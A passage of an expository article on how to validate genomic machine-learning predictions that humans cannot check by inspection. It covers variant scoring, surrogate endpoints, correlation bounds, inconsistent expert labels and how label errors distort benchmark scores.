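# Checking machine-learning predictions that humans cannot verify, with the genome as the main case

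## Why no one can check a genome prediction by reading the genome

Machine-learning models now predict what changes to human DNA will do, and researchers use the predictions to decide which of a patient's many genetic differences to investigate. In an interview with Beyer (2016), *Deep learning meets genome biology*, Brendan Frey, a University of Toronto professor who worked on computer vision before turning to genetics, explained how checking these predictions differs from checking most other machine learning. People recognise the objects in an ordinary picture, so they already know what an image classifier should find, and much the same is true of text and speech. But humans, Frey said, are "very bad" at interpreting the genome. Watson (2021), in *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, notes that a small child can sort pictures of animals, while an expert generally cannot predict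 anyone's health from a genetic sequence without a statistical model.

A person can check a photograph's caption by inspection, meaning by looking at the photograph and the caption together. This takes seconds and needs no equipment, because the ground truth, the fact that the prediction is about, is visible in the photograph. The ground truth is not visible in a DNA sequence. Frey also pointed out that the object in a photograph usually fills a good part of the frame, whereas the part of a DNA sequence that matters for a given question may be a millionth of the input. The rest is noise, and much of that noise has its own structure.

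### The biology in brief

DNA is a chain built from four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, and the human genome is about 3 billion letters long. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into a related molecule, RNA. For genes that code for proteins, the cell then cuts some pieces (introns) out of the RNA copy and joins the rest (exons), a step called splicing. The cell uses the finished RNA to build a protein, which is a chain of amino acids. Each group of three letters specifies one amino acid.

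About 2% of the genome codes for proteins. Much of what biologists know about the rest concerns gene regulation, the control of which genes are active, where and how strongly. A liver cell and a nerve cell carry nearly the same DNA but use different genes. Proteins called transcription factors attach to short DNA sequences and switch genes on or off, and the way a cell packs its DNA determines which stretches they can reach.

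A variant is a difference between one person's DNA and the reference sequence, often a single letter. A missense variant swaps one amino acid for another in a protein. Sickle cell anaemia comes from a missense variant that changes the letters GAG to GTG in one gene for haemoglobin. The same change in another gene can be harmless, and no one can tell from the letters alone which change causes disease. Biochemists identified the sickle-cell amino acid swap in the 1950s by breaking up the protein from patients' blood, long before anyone could read the gene.

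Non-coding variants, which lie outside the protein-coding 2%, are harder still. Such a variant can alter how the DNA is packed, how much RNA a cell makes and how the cell splices it (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*). The effect may also appear in one tissue and not in another, so a correct description of what the variant does has to specify a kind of cell.

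Most variants have little effect. Each person's genome differs from the reference at 3 to 4 million places, according to *Congenital hearing loss*, a 2025 article on gene-panel testing in England. About 8,500 of a person's variants are missense, and *AlphaMissense is better correlated with functional assays of missense impact* (2023) compares finding the one or two that might matter clinically to finding a needle in a haystack. Laboratories call a variant pathogenic if they judge that it causes disease and benign if they judge it harmless, adding "likely" to either label when the evidence is weaker. Everything in between is a variant of uncertain significance, or VUS. *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026) gives the range for a VUS as a 10% to 90% probability of causing disease, and estimates that about a third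 of reports from multi-gene tests include at least one.

Frey's move into genetics began with an answer like this. In 2002 a counsellor told him and his then wife that the baby they were expecting had a genetic problem, and that either nothing was wrong or something might be terribly wrong.

### Two kinds of model

A variant effect predictor takes in a variant and gives out a score for how damaging the variant is likely to be. Older predictors work from features that their designers chose, such as how little a position in the protein has changed across species, how different the two amino acids are chemically, and where in the folded protein the change falls. Newer ones start from raw sequence. As *From conservation scores to language models* (2026) explains, a protein language model trained on millions of sequences does not produce a harm score directly. One common way to get one is to compare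 the probabilities that the model assigns to the normal and the altered sequence. For a single swap, this amounts to

score = log p(altered amino acid) − log p(reference amino acid).

If the model gives the usual amino acid a probability of 0.30 at that position and the altered one 0.003, the score is log(0.01), or about −4.6 in natural logarithms. The score measures how unusual the swap would be among natural proteins. Treating an unusual swap as harmful is an inference, based on the fact that organisms with badly damaged proteins tend to leave fewer descendants, which should make damaging swaps rare.

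Most predictors score variants from 0 (least damaging) to 1 (most damaging). Livesey, Badonyi and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for releasing a variant effect predictor*, warn users against reading too much into these scores. A score very rarely indicates whether the variant weakens or strengthens a protein's function, though the two can cause different diseases. For some predictors, the same score means different things in different genes. Even a carefully calibrated score is only evidence towards a clinical label.

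Sequence-to-function models take in a stretch of DNA and predict what laboratory instruments would record along it: how active the genes are, where splicing happens, and which parts are open to transcription factors. AlphaGenome, the Google DeepMind model that Avsec and colleagues describe, takes a million letters at a time and predicts 5,930 such recordings, called tracks, for human DNA. Its successor also takes a chosen tissue, cell type or cell state as input, as Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues explain in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*.

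To score a variant with a model of this kind, a researcher runs it twice, once on the reference sequence and once on the same sequence with the letter changed, and compares the two outputs. For gene activity in blood, *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction* (2026) sets out the comparison as

S = log(mean predicted signal, altered + 0.001) − log(mean predicted signal, reference + 0.001),

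with each mean taken over the exons of the gene in question. The 0.001 keeps the logarithm defined when the model predicts no activity at all. If the mean falls from 2 to 1, S is about −0.69, which corresponds to a halving; a positive S means that the model predicts more activity from the altered sequence. A person who wanted to confirm that −0.69 by inspection could lay the two million-letter sequences side by side, find the one letter that differs, and be no wiser.

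A predicted halving is not a prediction of disease. Frey's group used this two-run comparison in its early work on splicing and flagged a mutation as potentially pathogenic when the outputs differed greatly. Frey acknowledged that a mutation may change the molecular measurement and leave the person healthy, or cause disease by a route the model does not cover, and that the model may be wrong.

### How many predictions there are

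Each of the 3 billion letters in the genome could change to any of three others, which gives about 9 billion possible single-letter changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), a public database, contains a prediction for every one of them, and an impact score that combines AlphaGenome with AlphaMissense, the company's predictor for missense variants. A person checking one entry per second, nonstop, would need about 285 years to finish. Google DeepMind calls testing each change in the laboratory "practically impossible" and says AlphaGenome has not been validated for clinical use.

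Knowledge is limited even in the small part of the genome that doctors test most. Across roughly 4,000 genes with known links to disease, over 90% of missense variants are classed as being of uncertain significance, according to *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* (Tejura, Chen and colleagues, 2026). For these variants, there is no settled answer to compare a model's score with.

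### Three ways ground truth can be out of reach

"Nobody knows the right answer" can describe quite different situations, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes a laboratory could obtain the answer, but obtaining many would be too expensive. The consortium behind the study by Tejura and colleagues used experiments that test thousands of variants at once, and produced data on 62,215 variants in ten genes. Adding 68 datasets from other groups brought the total to 255,354 variants in 40 genes, which the consortium estimates is 1% of the clinically relevant genome. That is fewer than three in every hundred thousand of the 9 billion possible changes. Structural biology has had the same shortage for longer. When DeepMind expanded its database of predicted protein structures to more than 200 million in 2022, experimenters had determined around 190,000 structures, about one for every thousand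 predictions. Cost is the most tractable of the three problems, because scientists can learn something about the rest from a sample of measurements. How much they can learn depends on whether the sample resembles the rest, and they do not choose genes or proteins to study at random.

In other cases no instrument can supply the answer today, because it depends on what later happens to people. Someone with a damaging variant in *PALB2*, a gene in which such variants raise the risk of breast cancer, may fall ill at 45, at 80 or never, so one healthy carrier does not refute a prediction of harm. The evidence appears only in groups. Tejura and colleagues, for example, used All of Us, a large American collection of DNA and health records, and found a raised risk of cancer among people whose variants in *PALB2* and three other genes had failed laboratory tests of function. Most recorded variants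 have no such group to study. ClinVar, the public database in which laboratories record their classifications, holds over 4 million variants, and 78% of them were each submitted by only one laboratory. Mighton and colleagues infer from this that most have probably been found in only one person.

Waiting for new evidence helps, but slowly. Harrison and Rehm (2019), in *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?*, followed 571,850 classifications that laboratories submitted to ClinVar over three and a half years. The laboratories revised 4,501 of them, or 0.79%. Some of the others were no doubt right from the start, but a classification can also remain unchanged because nobody has learned anything new about the variant.

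Watson recounts a well-known case in which a neural network trained on patient records rated people with both asthma and pneumonia as low risk. The records did show such patients surviving at high rates, but only because doctors knew the danger and sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide who could wait would have removed the treatment that produced the pattern. No single patient's recovery or death could have exposed the error, and the outcome data, taken at face value, supported it. The result surprised the doctors on the project because they already knew what asthma does to the lungs. Nobody has comparable expectations about a non-coding letter on chromosome 7, so a similar mistake there would surprise no one.

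The remaining difficulty is that the answer may depend partly on a human decision. Whether a variant stops a protein from working is a fact about the protein, but whether it is "likely pathogenic" also depends on a threshold chosen by a committee. In 2015 two American professional bodies set that threshold at greater than 90% certainty, which the committee itself called a "common, albeit arbitrary, definition", as quoted by Harrison and Rehm. Such thresholds change. Tejura and colleagues classify variants under a newer points system, which requires less evidence than the older rules to classify a variant as likely benign. Under it, 693 of their 13,050 benign or likely benign reclassifications rest on a single weak piece of evidence worth one point, and they expect many of those to be incorrect. A model that called such a variant harmless would match the label partly because of the scoring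 rules.

The diagnosis of high blood pressure shows the same thing without any genetics. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered their threshold from 140/90 to 130/80. Millions of Americans met the definition that day though their arteries had not changed, and a model that predicted the old diagnosis perfectly would have begun to make mistakes. Stating which part of a prediction concerns the body and which part concerns the diagnostic convention helps with this problem, whereas more measurement does not.

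### Oversight when the system is better than the judge

Oversight is the ability of people to detect and correct a system's errors. Usually, a competent person looks at an output and objects if it seems wrong. This works only if the person is right more often than the system when they disagree. Otherwise, acting on the objections adds at least as many errors as it removes.

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions about variants with 95% accuracy, and a judge answers the same questions, making mistakes independently of the system. If the judge is right 99% of the time, the system is wrong in about 84% of their disagreements, so overruling it is good policy. If the judge is right 80% of the time, the system is wrong in only about 17% of them, and a supervisor who sided with the judge would introduce nearly five errors for each one removed. A person reading raw DNA is roughly guessing,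 and for a judge who guesses, the figure is 5%. That is the system's ordinary error rate, so a disagreement gives the supervisor no evidence that the system is wrong. Real judges may do worse, because people and models that learned from the same sources tend to share mistakes, and a shared mistake produces no disagreement.

People can sometimes check the work of a system that outperforms them. Someone who could never find the prime factors of a very large number can still multiply the proposed factors together and see whether they give that number. There is no such short and reliable procedure for checking a prediction about a DNA variant. The score and the sequence together do not contain enough information for a person to confirm the prediction, so the evidence has to come from cells in a dish, relatives who do or do not share the disease, or the medical records of other carriers.

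## Deciding what a prediction should be checked against

Laboratory experiments, family histories and medical records measure different things, so checking a prediction begins with writing down exactly what the model predicts. The score of −0.69 in the earlier example means that changing one letter should halve the RNA that blood cells make from a particular gene. The closest measurement is the amount of that RNA in blood cells with and without the change. The score does not predict whether carriers fall ill, so a researcher who compared it with diagnoses would be testing both the model and a theory of the disease, and a mismatch would not show which was wrong.

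Laboratories can blur the two questions by their choice of words. In *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion*, Brnich, Abou Tayoun and colleagues (2019) set out guidance for ClinGen, a consortium that develops standards for interpreting variants. They ask laboratories to describe a test result as "functionally normal" or "functionally abnormal" and to keep "pathogenic" and "benign" for the clinical judgement, which draws on other evidence too. The word "damaging" can also confuse, because some diseases come from an overactive protein. A variant can cause such a disease by making the protein more active, and a test that looked only for lost activity would give a normal result.

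### From a DNA change to a patient's benefit

*The Impact of Genomic Variation on Function (IGVF) Consortium* (2023) describes the chain of effects that links a variant to a person's health. The variant changes the activity of a gene or protein, which disturbs the other genes and proteins that interact with it. That alters how cells and tissues behave, and eventually the person's health. Medicine adds another link, which is whether acting on the finding helps the patient. Models can score every variant in the genome within hours, according to *Seven points on the current state of AI in genomics*, Blekhman's (2026) report from a symposium in Chicago, but measurement generally gets slower and more expensive further along the chain.

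At the molecular link, researchers can measure how much RNA a gene produces, how the cell splices it, or how stable the resulting protein is. A single multiplexed assay, the kind of experiment Tejura and colleagues used, can cover tens of thousands of variants, according to *An Atlas of Variant Effects to understand the genome at nucleotide resolution* (Fowler, Adams and colleagues, 2023). Each additional variant therefore costs little to test, but developing a new assay can take considerable time and money, and one gene may need several.

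The next link is cell behaviour, such as whether cells survive, how fast they grow and what shape they take. Blekhman estimates that validating a single non-coding prediction in cells or mice takes months to years. Katie Pollard's group, for example, built a model called CardioAkita to predict how large rearrangements of DNA change the way it folds inside the cell. The group scored rearrangements found in people with congenital heart disease, then engineered stem cells to carry the ones with the largest predicted effects. The cells showed the predicted changes in folding, and genes involved in heart development behaved abnormally. Although the scoring was fast, the experiments took years. Because they used cells rather than whole hearts, it remains an inference that the rearrangements caused the patients' condition.

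Researchers study disease in carriers by comparing diagnoses and ages of onset within families or in biobanks such as All of Us. The analysis may be quick if the records already exist; otherwise researchers may have to wait decades.

Showing that treatment helps usually takes a randomised trial. *From Signal to Certainty* gives a median cost of about $19 million for a pivotal trial, the kind regulators rely on to approve a drug. It also reports that late-stage trials average about 630 patients and 38 months. Published median costs range from $19 million to $200 million, according to *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations*. These figures are for drug trials, and a trial of extra screening for carriers could cost much more or less.

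### Right about the molecule, wrong about the patient

Even when a prediction can be checked against disease, skipping the intermediate measurements is a problem, because only one of the three kinds of failure that Frey acknowledged to Beyer is a mistake by the model.

The predicted effect may be real but harmless. Brnich and colleagues give the example of abnormal splicing that shortens the end of a protein without impairing its function. In recessive conditions, where disease requires damage to both copies of a gene, a person with one damaged copy is usually well, even if the model predicted the damage correctly.

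The disease may also arise through a mechanism the model does not cover. A missense variant can leave a protein's function intact and still create a false splice site, so the cell cuts the RNA in the wrong place. A model of protein damage would score this variant as harmless, and it would be right about the protein.

The model may also be wrong about the quantity it was built to predict. If it predicts a splicing change and the carriers are all healthy, health records alone cannot show whether the prediction is false or the effect is harmless. Researchers can find out by measuring RNA from the carriers' cells, provided they sample a tissue in which the effect would occur. If the splicing has not changed, the model needs correcting. If it has, the model was right, and the remaining question is how much change the body tolerates.

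Mistakes can also cancel out. A model might wrongly predict that a variant changes splicing, when the variant causes disease by damaging the protein. If the prediction were checked against diagnoses, it would count as a success.

Frey's own system shows the value of separating the links. His group trained it to predict molecular measurements and found afterwards that it could distinguish disease mutations from benign ones. Since the training used no disease data, this success was evidence that the molecular measurements were related to disease.

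### How little two good correlations guarantee

Researchers who check the links separately still have to combine the results. Even if predictions correlate well with an assay and the assay correlates well with disease, the predictions may correlate much less well with disease, contrary to a common argument.

Let P be the prediction, A the assay result and D the disease risk, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with higher values meaning more harm. Let r1 be the correlation between P and A, and r2 the correlation between A and D. Both P and D can be split into a part that follows the assay and a remainder:

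P = r1·A + √(1 − r1²)·U

D = r2·A + √(1 − r2²)·V

U and V also have mean 0 and variance 1, and neither correlates with A. For variables on this scale, the correlation between P and D is the average of P × D. When the two lines are multiplied out, the terms containing A·U and A·V average to zero and A² averages to 1, which leaves

correlation(P, D) = r1·r2 + √((1 − r1²)(1 − r2²)) · correlation(U, V).

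The two studies reveal nothing about the correlation between U and V, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The correlation between prediction and disease can therefore lie anywhere within

r1·r2 ± √((1 − r1²)(1 − r2²)).

*When is correlation transitive* proves this result and shows that both ends of the range are attainable. With r1 = 0.8 and r2 = 0.7, the product is 0.56 and the square root is about 0.43, so the range runs from about 0.13 to 0.99. The predictions could therefore account for anywhere from less than 2% to about 98% of the variation in disease risk. With two correlations of 0.7, the range starts at −0.02, so even the sign could be wrong. The correlation is certain to be positive only if r1² + r2² is greater than 1, so two equal correlations must each exceed about 0.71.

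If U and V are unrelated, the answer is the product, 0.56, and *When is correlation transitive* shows that this is also the average over all possible arrangements. The product is a reasonable first guess when nothing else is known, but it shrinks as the chain gets longer, and three successive correlations of 0.8 give only 0.51.

There is often reason to expect the true figure to differ from the product. A noisy assay tends to make it higher, because the prediction and the disease may both follow the protein's real activity more closely than the assay does. It is lower if the model tends to score variants above their assay results where disease is rarer than the assay would suggest. Finding the true figure requires comparing predictions directly with disease.

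The bound also assumes that both correlations describe the same set of variants, but they often come from separate studies. Safer and Watson (2008) consider this situation in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*. If one study covered enzymes and the other covered heart muscle proteins, even the range from 0.13 to 0.99 is not guaranteed.

### When a substitute outcome can replace the real one

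Medical statisticians have worked on a similar problem for decades. Patients care about outcomes such as survival, which take years to observe, so drug trials often use a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement or physical sign that stands in for the outcome. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a trial of finasteride, a drug that researchers hoped would prevent prostate cancer. Detecting an effect on symptoms or deaths might have taken more than 50,000 men, so the trial counted cancers found by biopsy, which required about a third as many. But roughly 30% of men over 50 have a prostate cancer too small to notice, and fewer than 3% die of one, so the drug could have reduced positive biopsies without preventing any deaths.

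Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave the standard definition. A measurement is a valid surrogate if a test for any effect of treatment on the measurement is also a valid test for any effect on the true outcome. He turned this into conditions that researchers can examine. The surrogate has to carry information about the outcome, and it has to capture the whole effect of the treatment:

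λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t))

Here λ is the rate at which the outcome occurs at time t, S(t) is the surrogate's history up to that time, and x is the treatment. Once a doctor knows the surrogate's history, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the estimate of risk. Researchers must also rule out the unlikely case in which a treatment's effects on the surrogate cancel out exactly in the outcome.

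A correlation between surrogate and outcome shows only that the surrogate is informative. Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." Capturing the whole effect is far harder, as Prentice showed with breast cancer screening, where researchers wanted to count advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that the remaining cancers carry almost no risk of death, but strict enough that women with an advanced cancer face the same risk whether or not they had been screened, and meeting either requirement makes the other harder to meet.

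The best-known failure involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. Patients with ventricular arrhythmia, which starts in the heart's lower chambers, have almost four times the risk of cardiac death. Three drugs suppressed the arrhythmia, and American regulators approved them for severe cases before any trial had tested whether they prevented deaths. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested the drugs in heart attack survivors whose irregular beats they could suppress. Investigators stopped testing two of them, encainide and flecainide, after following patients for an average of ten months. By then, 63 of the 755 patients on those drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The third drug, moricizine, later proved to raise the risk of death too.

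Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox (*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*). The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. Fleming and DeMets can only speculate about the cause in this case. They consider the most important general reason for such failures to be that treatments can affect the outcome through unintended mechanisms unrelated to the disease.

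Prentice extended his condition from treatments to exposures in general, so it can be applied with a variant as the exposure and an assay result as the surrogate. The condition then requires that, among people whose variants gave the same assay result, disease risk does not depend on which variant a person carries. Many assays insert a compact copy of the gene that lacks introns, as *Reducing uncertainty in genetic testing with Saturation Genome Editing* points out, and such a copy cannot reveal a splicing fault. The condition could then fail, because two variants could score equally well even though one is harmless and the other severely disrupts splicing in the patient's own cells.

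Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular comparisons. Blood pressure may serve for comparing how well blood-pressure drugs protect against heart disease, but probably not for comparing cholesterol drugs. Similarly, an assay of enzyme activity may be a good proxy for one variant in a gene but not for a neighbouring variant. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding measurements that meet his conditions. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that even meeting them does not prove causation, because something else may influence both surrogate and outcome. Fleming and DeMets nevertheless recommend surrogates for deciding which treatments deserve a large trial. Assays seem similarly well suited to deciding which variants deserve closer study, where a mistake wastes some laboratory time.

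### Choosing a proxy and recording what it leaves out

The steps below combine these conditions with the procedure that Brnich and colleagues recommend for laboratory evidence.

1. Write the prediction as a statement that a measurement could contradict. Include the quantity, the direction and size of the change, and the kind of cell.
2. Write down the decision that depends on the prediction, and every link in the chain between the two. Choosing variants for further experiments may need only a molecular check. Offering someone preventive surgery needs evidence about disease.
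3. State how variants in this gene cause disease, for example through lost activity or excess activity, and choose an assay that can detect that mechanism.
4. Try the assay on variants already known to be harmful or harmless from other kinds of evidence. Brnich and colleagues advise starting from the assumption that an assay provides no evidence, and giving it weight only as far as these trials justify.
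5. List what the assay cannot detect, including other functions of the protein, other tissues and other stages of life. Add which people any health data came from. Doctors later applied the arrhythmia trial's result to kinds of heart disease that it had not studied, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*.

For the prediction of halved RNA, a researcher might record that the test measured RNA in cultured blood cells edited to carry the variant, and that it does not cover other tissues, development before birth, the function of the protein, or whether half the normal amount is enough for health. A normal result would then count against the model's prediction for blood, and nobody should later cite it as proof that the variant is benign.

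## How far expert judgement can serve as the check

Measurements are scarce, so researchers often test variant effect predictors against experts' labels. *Reasons and Resolutions for Inconsistent Variant Interpretation* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of 23 missense predictors that used laboratories' opinions in ClinVar as its gold standard. But experts infer these labels from evidence, and they cannot tell a variant's effect just by reading the DNA. The value of agreement with a label therefore depends on how experts reach their labels and how often they are right.

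### How a laboratory classifies a variant

Most clinical laboratories follow the ACMG/AMP guidelines of 2015. The initials stand for the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and its partner in the work, the Association for Molecular Pathology. Richards, Aziz and colleagues (2015), in *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants*, list 28 criteria. Sixteen of them count towards "pathogenic", with strengths that run from supporting through moderate and strong to very strong. The other twelve count towards "benign". The main kinds of evidence are these:

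- **Frequency.** If a variant makes up more than 5% of the copies of a gene in a large population database, it is benign on that ground alone. Absence from such databases is moderate evidence of harm.
- **Families.** It is strong evidence of harm if a child has the disease and a variant that neither parent carries. It is strong evidence against harm if affected relatives lack the variant.
- **Experiments.** A well-established laboratory test counts as strong evidence in either direction.
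- **Type of change.** A variant that should destroy a gene's product is very strong evidence of harm, provided that loss of this gene is a known cause of the disease.
- **Computer predictions.** These give only supporting evidence, and a laboratory may count them once however many programs it runs, because the programs rely on similar inputs.
- **Symptoms.** A patient whose illness points specifically to one gene provides supporting evidence.

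Rules then combine the criteria a variant meets into a label. Two strong criteria give "pathogenic", and two moderate plus two supporting criteria give "likely pathogenic". One moderate plus two supporting criteria, or conflicting evidence, gives "uncertain".

For *Reflexive standardization and the resolution of uncertainty in the genomics clinic*, Hedgecoe, Job and Clarke (2023) sat in on 290 meetings of a British genetics service and recorded how staff apply these rules. In one meeting, about a boy with developmental delay, a laboratory scientist reported that his variant was absent from population databases (moderate evidence), that software predicted harm (supporting), and that the gene has few harmless missense variants (supporting). Under the rules, this made the variant uncertain. She then suggested that it also lay in a stretch of the gene where databases listed disease-causing variants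 and no harmless ones, which would be a second moderate criterion. A consultant agreed, and the variant became likely pathogenic.

Both people applied the rules reasonably, but the label depended on whether somebody thought of that criterion and whether colleagues accepted it. It also depended on software, because the variant would have stayed uncertain without the supporting point for the computer prediction. Anyone who tests a new model against this label is therefore partly testing it against an older model.

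The guidelines deliberately leave room for judgement. Richards and colleagues allow laboratories to use "professional judgment" to move a criterion to a different strength. Some of the wording is also loose. One criterion is whether a variant is at "extremely low frequency" in the population, and Lin and colleagues report that laboratories have set the limit at 0.1%, 0.5% or 1%. The working group wrote the criteria after studying the protocols of eleven laboratories, then tested the scheme on variants that laboratories had already classified to make sure that it reproduced current practice. The test showed that the rules matched what experts were doing, but it could not show that the experts' classifications were correct.

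### How often laboratories disagree

*Performance of ACMG/AMP variant interpretation guidelines among nine laboratories* (Amendola, Jarvik and colleagues, 2016) tested the new guidelines on 99 variants that covered all five classes. All nine laboratories classified nine of the variants, and three laboratories classified each of the other 90. Every laboratory used both its own method and the new guidelines. The laboratories all chose the same class for only 34% of variants, and the new guidelines did no better than the laboratories' own methods. After emails and conference calls, agreement rose to 71% (70 of the 99 variants).

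These figures count "pathogenic" against "likely pathogenic" as a disagreement, although doctors usually treat the two alike. Caleshu and Ashley point out in *Taming the genome* (2016) that after discussion, the classifications of only 5% of the variants still differed in a way likely to affect a patient's care. They also suspect that the laboratories may have picked difficult variants. Among nearly 13,000 variants in ClinVar classified by more than one laboratory, 17% had conflicting classifications, which Caleshu and Ashley think may be a better estimate of the overall rate of disagreement.

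Amendola, Muenzen and colleagues (2020) repeated the study in *Variant Classification Concordance using the ACMG-AMP Variant Interpretation Guidelines*. They collected 158 variants from eight laboratories, in genes medically important enough that laboratories report findings in them even when testing for something else. Two further laboratories classified each variant independently. This time all three chose the same class for 54% of the variants, and 11% had a disagreement that could affect care. Of the variants submitted as "likely pathogenic", 63% were called uncertain by another laboratory, compared with 21% of those submitted as "pathogenic". These percentages are rough because the two classes together contained only 28 variants.

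Lin and colleagues give the 2020 rate of disagreement as 16%, measured after review. The comparable rate from 2016 is 29%, also measured after review, rather than the 66% measured before it. The 16% leaves out 18 disputed variants that nobody reviewed. If all of them remained in dispute, the rate would be 25%. Some of the improvement since 2016 is probably real, but the two studies used different variants, and the genes in the second are unusually well studied.

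More recent figures on disagreement come from databases. In July 2023, a Spanish database of hereditary cancer variants held 2,469 variants that at least two laboratories had classified. *SpadaHC* reports that the laboratories disagreed on 31.3% of these when five classes were used, on 16.4% when "likely pathogenic" was merged with "pathogenic" and "likely benign" with "benign", and on 3.4% in a clinically significant way. Lazareva, Barbitoff and colleagues (2024), in *Major Causes of Conflicting Interpretations of Variant Pathogenicity in Rare Disease*, examined 2.3 million ClinVar variants and found that 5.7% had been in conflict at some point between 2018 and 2024. This rate is low because the total includes variants that only one laboratory had classified, which cannot be in conflict. If such variants make up 78% of this set, as they do of ClinVar as a whole, the rate among the rest is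 about 26%.

Most of these conflicts involve the uncertain class. Only 6.4% of the conflicting variants that Lazareva and colleagues found were first classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. This helps anyone testing a model, because a test of whether variants are harmful or harmless has to leave out the uncertain ones anyway. But the test then covers the variants experts found easiest to classify, and provides little evidence about the ones where a prediction would be most useful.

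### What discussion can repair

Laboratories often disagree because one of them lacks information. Lin and colleagues describe a project in which laboratories re-examined 242 variants that they had classified differently. Nearly half of the disagreements disappeared when one of the laboratories involved repeated its analysis with newer data. Sharing unpublished records, such as which relatives carried the variant, resolved nearly 30%. Training can also reduce disagreement. *An Initial Survey of the Performances of Exome Variant Analysis* reports on 53 Chinese laboratories that received the same patient data. Many misunderstood and misapplied the criteria at first, and their results became more consistent after training.

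When the project with 242 variants ended, the laboratories still disagreed about 31 of them. They had seen each other's evidence but still weighed it differently. For instance, they disagreed about how common a variant must be before its frequency counts as evidence against its causing disease. Amendola and colleagues concluded in 2016 that laboratories may never reach complete consensus, because classification calls for judgement even when everyone follows the same rules.

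Discussion cannot supply evidence that nobody has or expose a mistake that everyone in the room is making. It also makes the labels less independent. When three laboratories reach the same class on a conference call, their agreement may be closer to one opinion than to three. Hedgecoe and colleagues found that staff in one British centre were influenced by how much they trusted the work of others. The rise in agreement from 34% to 71% is therefore weak evidence that the labels became more accurate, although the data sharing behind part of that rise probably did improve them.

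### Agreed labels that were wrong

Between 2005 and 2007, a respected Boston laboratory sent seven patients reports that listed one of two harmless variants as the cause of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that can cause sudden death. All seven patients were of African or unspecified ancestry. The studies that first linked the variants to the disease had found neither in healthy people, but their comparison groups numbered only 85 and 100, and neither study explicitly included people of African ancestry.

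Larger databases later showed that these two variants, and three others also thought to cause the disease, are much more common in Black Americans than in White Americans. Depending on the variant, 2.9% to 27.1% of Black Americans are carriers. The disease affects about 1 person in 500, so even if every Black patient had the most common variant, only about 1 in 135 carriers would have the disease. Better comparison groups would have prevented the mistake, and they need not have been large. Even for the least common variant, a random group of 100 Black Americans has a 95% chance of including at least one carrier.

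Wrongly labelling a variant as the cause of a patient's heart disease can also harm the patient's relatives. Those who carry the variant may give up sport and attend years of unnecessary heart checks. Those who don't may be told they are safe and stop having checks, even though the real cause of the disease in their family is still unknown.

The same thing still happens to other populations. AZoLifeSciences' *Lack of Genetic Diversity in Reference Groups Leads to Misdiagnoses* (2025) describes two people of Pacific Island ancestry with inherited heart disease. Geneticists thought a variant they both carried was the likely cause, until a team led by the Garvan Institute in Australia found that it is common among healthy people from Oceania. In hearing loss, *GDC* reports that curators reclassified 640 variants as benign or likely benign. The Human Gene Mutation Database, a catalogue of published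 claims, had listed these variants as disease-causing or possibly disease-causing. The curators reclassified 467 of them because they are too common to cause the disease.

It is harder to say how many current labels are wrong. *Integrating enriched case data from national laboratory testing with population-based case-control analyses* compared how often women with and without breast cancer carry particular missense variants. Of 120 that ClinVar lists as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, 24 had data pointing towards benign, a larger share than a reader of the labels would expect. At least one of the 24 is known to raise the risk of cancer, though by less than a typical pathogenic variant does, and the data suggest the same for four more, so the result does not mean that a fifth of the labels are false.

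The rate at which laboratories revise their classifications is another indication of how reliable expert judgement is, though it varies widely between laboratories. In *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS*, Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues (2024) followed 151,368 variants at four American laboratories and found that 96.7% kept their classification. But the two laboratories that had recorded every evaluation had evaluated most variants only once. Among the variants they re-evaluated, 12% changed at one laboratory and 25% at the other, including moves between subdivisions of the uncertain class. These rates may be too high for variants in general, because laboratories have more reason to re-evaluate a variant when new evidence appears. When Emory University's laboratory reanalysed more than 16,000 of its variants, it changed about 6%, mostly from uncertain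 to benign or likely benign, according to Lin and colleagues.

Pathogenic and benign labels are more stable than those in between. In the study by Bennett and colleagues, fewer than 1% of variants with these labels were reclassified, and reclassifications overall were 4.3 times as likely to be towards benign as towards pathogenic. Ancestry may also affect how long people wait for an uncertain result to be resolved. *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry* found an average wait of 2.6 years for White patients and 3.3 years for Black patients, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for testing laboratory and family history.

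### What label errors do to a test

Suppose a test contains 100 variants, each either harmful or harmless, and 90 of them are labelled correctly. A perfect model would contradict the ten wrong labels, so it would score 90% despite making no mistakes.

Now take a model that is right about 92 of the variants and repeats half of the labellers' mistakes:

| | Label right | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
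| Model right | 87 | 5 | 92 |
| Model wrong | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The model matches the label on 87 variants where both are right and 5 where both are wrong, so it scores 92% and ranks above the perfect model.

More generally, let e be the share of labels that are wrong, m the share of variants the model gets wrong, and s the share that both get wrong. With two classes,

score = 1 − e − m + 2s.

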